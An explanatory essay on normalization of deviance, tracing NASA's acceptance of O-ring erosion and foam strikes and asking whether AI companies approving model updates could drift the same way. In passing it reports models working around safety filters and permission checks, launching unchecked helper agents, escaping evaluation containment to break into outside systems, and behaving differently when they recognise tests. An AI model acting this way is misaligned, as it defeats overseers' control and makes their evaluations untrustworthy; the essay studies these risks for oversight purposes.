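# Normalization of deviance and the approval of AI updates

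## What normalization of deviance means and how AI updates are approved

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own original standard as normal. The term comes from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which the American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA, the US space agency, kept flying the space shuttle even though seals in its booster rockets repeatedly came back damaged. In January 1986 one of these seals failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch with seven people aboard. Investigators used the same idea after NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

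The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because of how AI companies release their products. Anthropic, a leading developer, released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and it judges each new model partly by comparing it with recent ones. These comparisons are useful, but small losses can add up over many releases if each looks tolerable next to the last and nobody compares the new model with older ones. Whether this happens to AI systems depends on how closely their reviews resemble NASA's.

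### The repeating cycle

To normalize, in this sense, is more than to grow used to something. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, locates the change in official decisions. NASA's engineers and managers at first treated evidence that the design was not performing as predicted as a signal of potential danger. After analysis they reinterpreted the same evidence as acceptable. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls how she pieced this history together from archives holding more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, and how she found in them a decision sequence of five steps that repeated launch after launch:

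1. A flight comes back with damage that the design did not predict, which is a signal of potential danger.
2. The people responsible acknowledge the danger officially.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. The organization officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies again.

The problem is the standard that engineers apply at the review. According to Vaughan, the first decision to accept damage set a numerical engineering standard, and a successful flight then turned that standard into a precedent. When later flights returned with more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which had allowed for none. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA's body of engineering experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations. A near miss, an event that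 could have caused serious harm but did not, therefore counted in favour of the next launch. In a hypothetical case where each review tolerates 10% more than the one before it, ten reviews multiply the tolerated amount by about 2.6, even though no single increase looks large.

Vaughan found that each decision seemed correct and even unremarkable to the people who made it, and that they could see where the decisions were leading only in hindsight.

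NASA's engineers and managers also followed the rules. Vaughan told the journalist John Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she had chosen the case as an example of misconduct, then discovered that the supposed violations were entirely consistent with NASA's procedures. The clearest example is the waiver, a recorded decision to proceed although a requirement is not met. Members of the presidential commission on the accident took "waive" to mean "ignore", but Vaughan explains that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that engineers and managers could get only after an extra review. An auditor checking whether everyone had followed procedure would have found the paperwork in order. Worse, the paperwork reassured people. In *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, Vaughan told Emilie Le Beau Lucchesi that people at NASA shared a belief that flying would be safe if everyone did everything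 possible and followed all the rules.

Vaughan holds that the cycle ran for years only because precedent combined with two other conditions. One is a "culture of production", in which engineers as well as managers took compromises between safety, cost and schedule for granted. The other is "structural secrecy", in which an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem even when nobody conceals anything. NASA's pre-launch review began at the lowest level with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but these had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. The senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their analysis, so the review, according to Vaughan's *System Effects*, ratified the pattern instead of reversing it.

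The five steps also describe ordinary, competent engineering, so they cannot by themselves distinguish learning from normalization. No ground test could reproduce all the forces that act on a shuttle in flight, so engineers had to learn from what came back, and sometimes the right response to a surprise is to revise the expectation. A better test is whether anyone can explain the surprise and whether anyone still compares the revised standard with the original one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that engineers understood what was happening to the seals and the foam, "but they never understood why".

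### What counts as an update

In AI, the next update corresponds to the next launch. An update is any change to a deployed AI system that can alter its behaviour. The most visible kind is a new model with new weights, the numerical parameters a developer sets through training. A developer can also train an existing model further, which adjusts its weights without replacing the model.

Other updates don't change the weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and a developer can rewrite it in an afternoon. When Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it found room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It addressed these largely by changing the system prompt of its chat service, and left fixes in training to later models. Safeguards can also change without changing the weights. According to Anthropic's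 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

An AI system also includes tools and the software that connects the model to them, often called a harness. OpenAI updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent, when it released the model GPT-6 Astra, and credited the gain in speed to the two changes combined. A reviewer who tested the new model in the old harness would have tested a system that customers do not use. Memory makes this problem worse, because a system that stores notes from past work and reads them later can behave differently from one week to the next without any release.

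### What a review before release consists of

When leading developers release a new model, they publish a system card that reports the tests they ran and the conclusions they drew. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has the usual parts.

The evaluation suite is the set of tests, scoring rules and graders that a developer uses to judge a version. Some tests measure capability, or what the model can do for someone who tries hard to get it. For biological weapons, Anthropic combined automated tasks with exercises in which specialists tried to plan an attack with the model's help and then rated that help from 0 to 4. For much of this work, the company used an earlier snapshot without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Other tests measure behaviour, or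 what the model tends to do, such as whether it complies with harmful requests, gives false reports of its own work, or respects limits on its access. People grade some of these tests. For others, developers use a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's answers. Since suites change from release to release, a careful developer keeps some test items the same, called anchor items, so that scores from different editions can be linked.

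Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself. Outside groups ran others, including METR, an independent evaluator that examined whether the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic also monitored the model's outputs when its own staff used it. In fewer than 0.01% of them, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. When deciding whether to approve the model, Anthropic bases its risk level on the capabilities of the release candidate and the trends across earlier snapshots.

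The reference version is the version a reviewer compares a proposed update with, and the choice can change whether the update looks like a regression. On its automated audit of behaviour, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior compared to Opus 5", but judged it better behaved than either Mythos 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was released more recently than Mythos 5, the direct predecessor of Mythos 5.1. All three older models came out in June or July 2026, so these comparisons cover about three months of change. The detailed results were also mixed. Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse, and accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify, somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

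OpenAI also compares new models with earlier ones. It reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests and refused fewer harmless ones. It called this a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. Sometimes a developer also reuses its reasoning about an earlier model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the model's safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cites the company's earlier judgement that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, which is the risk that a model itself acts against what its developers and users intend. It then reports no new concerning properties of that kind in Opus 5. Reusing earlier reasoning is a sensible way to save work when little has changed, but it carries any error in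 the earlier judgement into the later one.

Incremental approval means approving each change by comparing it with the most recently approved version. The cards do not show purely incremental approval, since Anthropic compares with several models and also applies fixed limits.

### Worse than the last, worse than the first, or safe enough

A reviewer can ask whether a new version is worse than the last one. In practice, this comparison needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss on a measure that reviewers still count as "no worse". A reviewer can also ask whether the new version is worse than the first one. This comparison needs a fixed reference, a version that stays the same over many updates, and it measures cumulative drift, the total change since that version. Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the steady decline that can follow when each "no worse" decision is based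 on a comparison with the latest approved product.

Judging whether a version is safe enough requires an absolute threshold, which is a limit on measured behaviour or risk that does not depend on how any earlier version scored.

Suppose a test measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, and the developer has set a limit of 2%. Any increase in that rate counts as worse. The figures are invented.

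| First version | Last version | Proposed version | Worse than the last? | Worse than the first? | Within the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0% | 2.6% | 2.3% | No | Yes | No |
| 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | Yes | No | Yes |

The middle line is the dangerous case, because a team that compared the model only with the last version would record an improvement and approve it, even though it fails the limit and complies more than twice as often as the first version did. The same team might reject the model on the bottom line, which is acceptable.

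How bad a real score looks can also depend on which earlier model it is compared with. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's results for three models on a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. GPT-5.2 scored 97.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. GPT-5.5 therefore failed about eighteen times as often as GPT-5.4 (3.7% against 0.2%), but only about a quarter more often than GPT-5.2 (2.9%). Neither comparison shows whether a 3.7% failure rate is tolerable, and Mowshowitz doubted that a test on which a model could score 99.8% was realistic.

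Developers sometimes distinguish between relative and absolute judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. An absolute judgement can also change for reasons that have little to do with comparing versions. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to its own greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

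Absolute thresholds also have problems. When every recent model far exceeds a numerical threshold, it no longer helps reviewers tell the models apart, and they go back to comparing models with each other. For example, on a test of practical virology knowledge, Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the human experts' average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55.

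Other thresholds are defined only in words. A model crosses CB-1, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses that threshold. It applied the matching protections anyway because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones that had already received them, so precedent favoured caution in this case. A model crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic found "modest capability gains" over Mythos 5 and Opus 5 but judged that serious weaknesses still kept the model below this threshold.

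Two months later Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher score would have changed the answer. As he describes it, the new model is moderately more capable than the old one, its scores rise, and Anthropic then decides whether they cross a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are right, but he is not convinced that the method would identify, in advance, the model that finally makes a large jump.

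## How NASA came to accept O-ring erosion and foam strikes

### The booster seals, 1977 to 1985

Workers assembled each of the shuttle's two booster rockets at the launch site by joining segments of its steel casing. At each of these "field joints," two rubber O-rings, little more than a quarter of an inch thick, sealed in the hot gas, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. The second ring was a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch either ring.

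*An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, dates the first sign of trouble to a ground test in 1977. Engineers filled a casing with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The two halves of the joint bent apart by as much as 0.052 inch, which weakened the squeeze on the O-rings. Thiokol had predicted that the halves would press together and squeeze the rings harder. It doubted that this "joint rotation" mattered and scheduled no further tests of it.

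Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In January 1978 his branch chief, John Miller, signed a memo that called a tighter seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". A year later he signed another that called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

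NASA ranked shuttle parts by what would happen if they failed. In November 1980 it put the solid rocket motor's field joint in category 1R, for parts that had a backup but whose total failure could destroy the shuttle. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. The shuttle first flew in April 1981. After the second flight, that November, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inch. They found no deeper primary O-ring erosion in a field joint after any later flight. NASA did not report the damage at the top-level readiness review for the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

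New tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the second ring stopped working as a backup after the joint rotated. On December 17 they moved the joint to Criticality 1, the category for parts without a backup. The joint now broke NASA's rule that such systems must survive a single failure, so the program needed a waiver. Headquarters approved it in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Yet managers testified that they had still expected the second ring to work unless the parts of a joint fitted unusually badly, and some documents at Thiokol and Marshall kept listing the joint under its old category, 1R.

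In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave a different order of events, in which NASA raised the joint to Criticality 1, later demoted it to 1R, and closed the problem out in the month before the Challenger accident. The Presidential Commission's version is better supported because it dates both classifications and quotes the revised entry of December 1982. The outdated documents may explain the Board's account. The order matters because the Board cites the demotion as evidence that official risk ratings fell over time. The formal rating for the O-rings became stricter, even as the arguments for flying became more permissive.

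Those arguments developed in 1984. The tenth flight, in February, came back with eroded O-rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint, where the casing meets the nozzle. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held pressure. Marshall concluded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches", although the margin between the two figures was less than 6% and the calculation applied only to a ring that had already sealed.

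Some of the O-ring damage came from the test used to check the seals. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped in air to test the seal, but at low pressure the putty could hold the air and hide a faulty ring. NASA therefore raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later reached the rings through them. Field joints had shown one problem in the first nine flights, but after the change more than half of all missions had a field joint problem. For the nozzle joints, the share of flights with problems rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew that the higher pressure was connected to these problems, but they kept it because they wanted to be sure the test reached the ring itself.

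In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest yet. Gas blew past primary rings in both boosters, blackened the grease behind them and heated a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, then judged the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". Marshall's project-level briefing on the damage ran to 18 pages, but by the top-level review it was down to one page that did not mention temperature. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away, which in a real motor it must do within a fraction of a second. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

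In June engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its primary ring had never sealed. The ring had eroded by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the secondary ring had eroded by 0.032 inch. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, imposed a launch constraint, which requires engineers to resolve a problem or justify flying with it before the next launch. He then waived it for six consecutive flights. He reasoned that an earlier, weaker leak check had missed a bad ring and that the stronger check would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too.

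Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his management in July that the same failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on all the erosion found so far. They urged faster work on a solution and advised that it was safe to keep flying. In October, another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!"

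Then, in December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell of Thiokol gave 17 reasons for closing the erosion problem, though the company was still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch, someone marked the problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system. Mulloy called this an error and said it was why the launch constraint did not come up in the readiness reviews. His explanation fits the dates poorly, because the top-level review took place on January 15, when the system recorded only that Thiokol had asked for closure.

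### The teleconference before Challenger

The forecast for the morning of January 28 was about 26°F. At 8:45 the evening before, engineers and managers at Thiokol, Marshall and the Florida launch site began a conference call. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, collects participants' testimony about the call. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would seal more slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. By the time the first ring failed, the joint might have opened too far for the second to seal it.

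Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. Someone pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring in October at 75°F, which seemed to be evidence against temperature as the cause. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April.

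Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then said the managers had to decide. He told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. Lund testified that in earlier dealings with Marshall, Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol could not do.

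No one could have met this demand. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, told Boisjoly that five of the joints did not fail even on the fatal launch. So a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them.

Better evidence was available, but the participants had compared only the flights that came back with damage, and these showed no clear pattern with temperature. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, a comparison nobody had made before the launch. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. These figures match the Commission's records when only field joints are counted. Nozzle joints had also eroded on many warm flights, which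 may have made the pattern harder to see at the time.

### The foam, 1981 to 2003

A layer of foam kept ice from forming on the shuttle's external tank, which held extremely cold fuel. NASA's original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, so the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry had to withstand only tiny impacts, of less than 0.006 foot-pounds. But the tank shed such debris on the first flight, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles afterward. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for flight if they had known what the tank would shed.

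The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) follows the problem through the next two decades. Shuttles came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. NASA had always planned to replace some tiles between flights, so it came to see foam damage as a maintenance task. Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a block of foam near where the front of the shuttle attached to the tank.

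For many years NASA classified serious foam losses as "In-Flight Anomalies". Under this procedure, engineers had to fix the problem, or show that it did not threaten the shuttle or its crew, before the next launch. The way NASA handled the larger events changed over time:

| Flight | What happened | How NASA handled it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | The ramp lost a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches | Closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, without correcting the cause |
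| January 1990 | Five patches of foam came off, the largest extending into the ramp | Added small vent holes to the foam and closed the anomaly |
| June 1992 | A piece of about 26 by 10 inches came off, and a tile had the largest area of damage in the shuttle's history | One office called the damage an "accepted flight risk"; another said that foam loss was not a safety issue |
| April 1993 | Debris damaged a large area of tile | Called the event "in-family" |
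| November 1997 | Inspectors counted 308 hits after a change in how NASA made the foam | Tried fixes over nine flights, then closed the anomaly |
| October 2002 | The ramp lost a piece measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which struck a booster | Assigned an "action" instead of declaring an anomaly |

NASA called a problem "in-family" if it had seen, analyzed and understood that problem before. The agency introduced the label after Challenger so that unfamiliar, "out-of-family" problems would get more attention. But this meant familiar problems got less attention, and a problem could become familiar simply by happening often. NASA treated foam loss as in-family without understanding it. The Board's tests suggested that the mechanisms NASA blamed for much of the foam loss could not operate in the conditions of a launch.

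The 1997 case shows how NASA's standard shifted from the design rule to past experience. NASA classed the number of hits as out-of-family because it was far outside what earlier flights had seen. It investigated, changed the foam, and then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". According to the Board, this was only the level of earlier flights, which had also broken the design rule.

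The foam strike on STS-112 in October 2002 left a gouge about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the foam covering part of a booster. The group that analyzed launch photographs recommended declaring an anomaly. Program managers instead asked the tank team to find the cause and propose a correction by December 5, although the next shuttle was due to fly on November 10. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's next mission returned.

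At the readiness review on October 31, the tank's manager argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that the ramp's design had not changed and that the chance of another loss was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The design had changed, and the Board observed that the last argument could equally mean the chance of foam loss was just as high as before. NASA's safety office put the probability of avoiding another such loss at 99%. The Board found seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures of the left ramp, or about 10%, though two of the seven were discovered only after the accident.

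NASA's rules did not require anyone to discuss the October strike at Columbia's readiness review because it was classified only as an "action", and the review documents do not mention it. Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, and foam hit it 81.9 seconds into the flight. Engineers wanted pictures of the left wing, but managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images without explaining how. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the engineers again had to prove danger, and that only the pictures could have helped them do it. Boeing, a contractor, estimated the damage with a model applied at 400 times its validated limits. Columbia broke apart on its return, and all seven people aboard died.

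### Precedent, pressure and secrecy

After the first acceptance, further damage looked like evidence that the shuttle was behaving as expected, and the range of damage NASA accepted grew like what the Board called an "elastic waistband". By 1984 NASA accepted up to 0.090 inch of O-ring erosion, and Mulloy later told the Presidential Commission that a ring could seal with 0.125 inch missing. He called this a safety factor of two and a half over the 0.053 inch of erosion on the second flight, although the ring was not designed to erode at all.

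Engineers also examined incidents one at a time. *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how this weakened the warnings. Some signals were mixed, because a damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, which suggested that a fix had worked. Others seemed weak, such as the January 1985 leak, which followed unusual cold that was unlikely to return to Florida. Frequent damage came to seem routine. A chart of all the flights might have countered each of these impressions, but NASA had no systematic way to follow trends before either accident.

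Production pressure helped determine which problems received that kind of study. In Vaughan's account, NASA stopped flying to repair a cracked fuel duct in a main engine because the threat was obvious, but it did not make time to thoroughly analyze ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Before Columbia, NASA was trying to complete ten flights in less than 16 months so that it could launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Some senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, while employees described a great deal. The Board thought the evidence favored the employees.

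Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy explains why senior managers did not correct the pattern. The 1985 cold-weather warning was lost when Marshall condensed its briefing for the top-level review. The launch constraint never reached the program's senior levels, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report it.

### Rival explanations

The Presidential Commission put more weight on poor communication and bad management. It concluded that the people who approved Challenger's launch would probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not heard about Thiokol's objections. The Commission also found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer.

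This explains the final night well, but it is less convincing about the preceding years. Headquarters had approved the waiver in 1983, and the Commission itself judged that the August 1985 briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. Poor communication explains even less about the foam. Managers discussed the October 2002 strike openly at a top-level review, where NASA's head of safety questioned the reasons for flying before the participants accepted the risk. Vaughan accepts that individuals failed but thinks the causes lay in the organization, so replacing people or repairing one part would not be enough. The same pattern recurred 17 years later under different managers, which supports her view.

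A harsher explanation is that managers knew the danger and gambled with it to protect the schedule. Two NASA officials told the Presidential Commission that NASA approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, though the official who signed it denied this. Boisjoly believed Thiokol's managers were under great pressure to launch. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that NASA sometimes grounded the shuttle for months over faults it recognized as dangerous. Managers willing to gamble with a crew would have had little reason to do that. The schedule may still have affected what they were ready to believe, and Vaughan argues that it did.

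Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette. A shuttle flies with damaged seals, nothing happens, and people lower their standards "because we got away with it last time". The Board replied that the comparison is possible only in hindsight, since someone playing Russian roulette knows they may be about to die, while NASA's managers thought each launch was safe. This is a fair description of what the managers believed, but it doesn't answer Feynman's main point, that their reasoning was bad whether or not they knew they were gambling. The Board agreed with him on this, and elsewhere in its report quoted his warning that erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred".

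The Board's support for Vaughan is not independent confirmation, because she was on its staff and largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The records of what NASA measured and decided are separate evidence. They support the main pattern but don't settle how much people understood at the time.

The disagreement is sharpest over Challenger. In Vaughan's account, the normalization of erosion began with the damage on the second flight. Yet Miller's memo had warned of catastrophic failure more than three years before the shuttle first flew, and by late 1985 Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors. He said so to his colleagues on the repair team but, in his words, "not to the right people". Normalization therefore describes NASA's official position better than the views of everyone who worked on the seals. Columbia fits the theory more closely, because the Board found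 no comparable series of memos expressing concern about foam in the years before the accident.

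## Judging whether the NASA pattern fits AI updates

### The case for the analogy

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument that AI companies are repeating NASA's history. It examines the leading AI developers for each of four mechanisms drawn from research on organizational failure.

They begin with production pressure, arguing that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle. They say people who urge caution now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before Challenger's launch. This is plausible, but the support they cite is general writing about AI races, including a 2014 book and a 2016 mathematical model. They cite no record of a release meeting where this happened.

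The next mechanism is false assurance from success. Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, so each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Barkett and colleagues point to July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that a model can behave dangerously in ways its developer did not expect, but it is weaker evidence of false assurance because developers did not treat such events as routine. Anthropic, for example, raised its alignment risk rating afterwards.

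As evidence of structural secrecy, they cite safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that their employers put products first. These accounts are first-hand, though people who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical of the staff. They add that red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, may document a problem without having the authority to stop a release.

Barkett and colleagues think weakened oversight may be the most advanced of the four. AI companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator. But they also call AI governance "embryonic", and oversight can't have weakened if it never existed. The Boeing comparison is stronger as a criticism of self-certification than as evidence of drift.

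Barkett and colleagues write that they cannot offer "a smoking gun", and that one would also expect the departures and the revised safety policies from organizations learning under difficult conditions. They acknowledge that AI developers know much more about this kind of risk than NASA did at a comparable stage, but they doubt that knowing about it is enough.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell the two explanations apart, but leave the test to future research. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and make its thresholds stronger or more precise, whereas if it is normalizing deviance, they should follow competitive events and make the wording more permissive. This will be hard to test when rivals release important models every few weeks, because almost any revision will come soon after a release. A researcher would have to show that revisions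 cluster after competitors' releases more than chance would predict. The stated reason for a revision also matters, because a safety finding can justify relaxing a rule, for example when a test turns out to flag harmless behaviour.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger uses the term more narrowly, to describe trust in the output of AI agents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, by the software developer Willison (2025), quotes his essay at length. A model can ignore its instructions, especially during a prompt injection attack. Companies still let its output trigger consequential actions, and since this usually goes well, they gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time". Feynman had criticized NASA's reasoning about the O-rings in almost the same words.

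Rehberger's version matches the NASA pattern more closely in some ways than the broader one does. Security engineers already have a standard of checking untrusted input before acting on it, and a company could count how often its staff still review an agent's actions. But staff can stop making these checks while the model stays the same, so a review of new versions alone would miss the change. Rehberger's argument, as Willison quotes it, also doesn't include such counts.

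### How AI updates differ from shuttle flights

An engineer could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch and compare it with a design that allowed none. Many AI behaviours have no such measure and no written limit. Nobody has specified, for instance, how much a chatbot may flatter users before it counts as a fault. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI failures are more diffuse, but argue that this should increase concern, because people cannot correct failures they cannot see. They are right that drift in a vague quality is harder to notice, but without an original standard it is also harder to establish that anyone has departed from one. Normalized deviance therefore applies best where a developer has committed in advance to a specific standard, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers or a rule that agents must not bypass permission checks.

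Each new AI model is also a different system from the last, whereas the shuttle kept flying with the same joint design. This makes the situations less alike, but it gives AI developers even less reason to rely on precedent than NASA managers had, since the 24 flights the joint had survived were at least tests of the same design.

A more reassuring difference is that developers can often reverse an update by restoring the old version, while nobody could undo Columbia's launch. But restoring a model does not undo harm it has already caused, and a developer cannot recall weights that the public has downloaded. Old versions also become unavailable. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared answers from xAI's Grok 3, collected in February 2026, with answers from Grok 4.3, collected in July. The newer model had stopped adapting its answers to liberal users but still adapted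 them to conservative ones. People outside xAI cannot investigate this change much further because they can no longer query Grok 3.

AI developers also have far more data than NASA had. If every launch carries the same independent risk, then after 24 launches without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as about 12% per launch, at the 95% confidence level. After a million conversations without a serious failure, the same calculation gives a limit of about three in a million. This is an advantage as long as somebody would recognize a failure and future conversations resemble past ones. But the limit applies only to the version that held those conversations, and an update can change the rate.

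Other differences, including speed, make AI reviews more vulnerable than NASA's. NASA took almost five years to complete 24 shuttle flights, while a developer that adjusts a system prompt or a tool every week makes 24 updates in less than six months. The developer's reviewers therefore have less time to study each change and more opportunities to set a precedent.

The organization that approves an AI update usually also writes the tests. It chooses the questions, the scoring rules and the judge model, so it can lower the effective standard without changing the official limit. Outside evaluators reduce this problem only for the parts they test.

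Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas an O-ring erodes by the same amount whether or not anyone plans to inspect it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites research showing that models can often tell when someone is testing them. It also notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

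Kaplan's own experiment shows that a test can miss a change even without this kind of recognition. He trained a small model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. A difference appeared only at 90%. When the model answered without reasoning, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and then lets customers turn it off could therefore approve the model without detecting that its behaviour had worsened. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates cause it.

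### Whether small changes add up

The analogy also assumes that small changes accumulate, which depends on whether they tend to go in the same direction. Suppose that each update changes a score by an independent random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Some of the changes cancel out. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of updates, reaching 5 points after 25 updates. If every update instead lowers the score by half a point, the loss after 25 updates is 12.5 points.

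| Number of updates | Standard deviation of the total, random changes | Total loss, constant bias of 0.5 point | Average of the worst loss reached so far, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 5 | 12.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 7.4 |

A bias half the size of the random variation is hard to see at first, but the accumulated bias equals the random spread after four updates and is two and a half times as large after 25. Such a bias could arise if training kept rewarding the same fault, such as flattery that users like, or if reviewers routinely accepted small losses for the sake of gains elsewhere. If developers repair whatever got worse in the last version, the total will spread more slowly than the table suggests.

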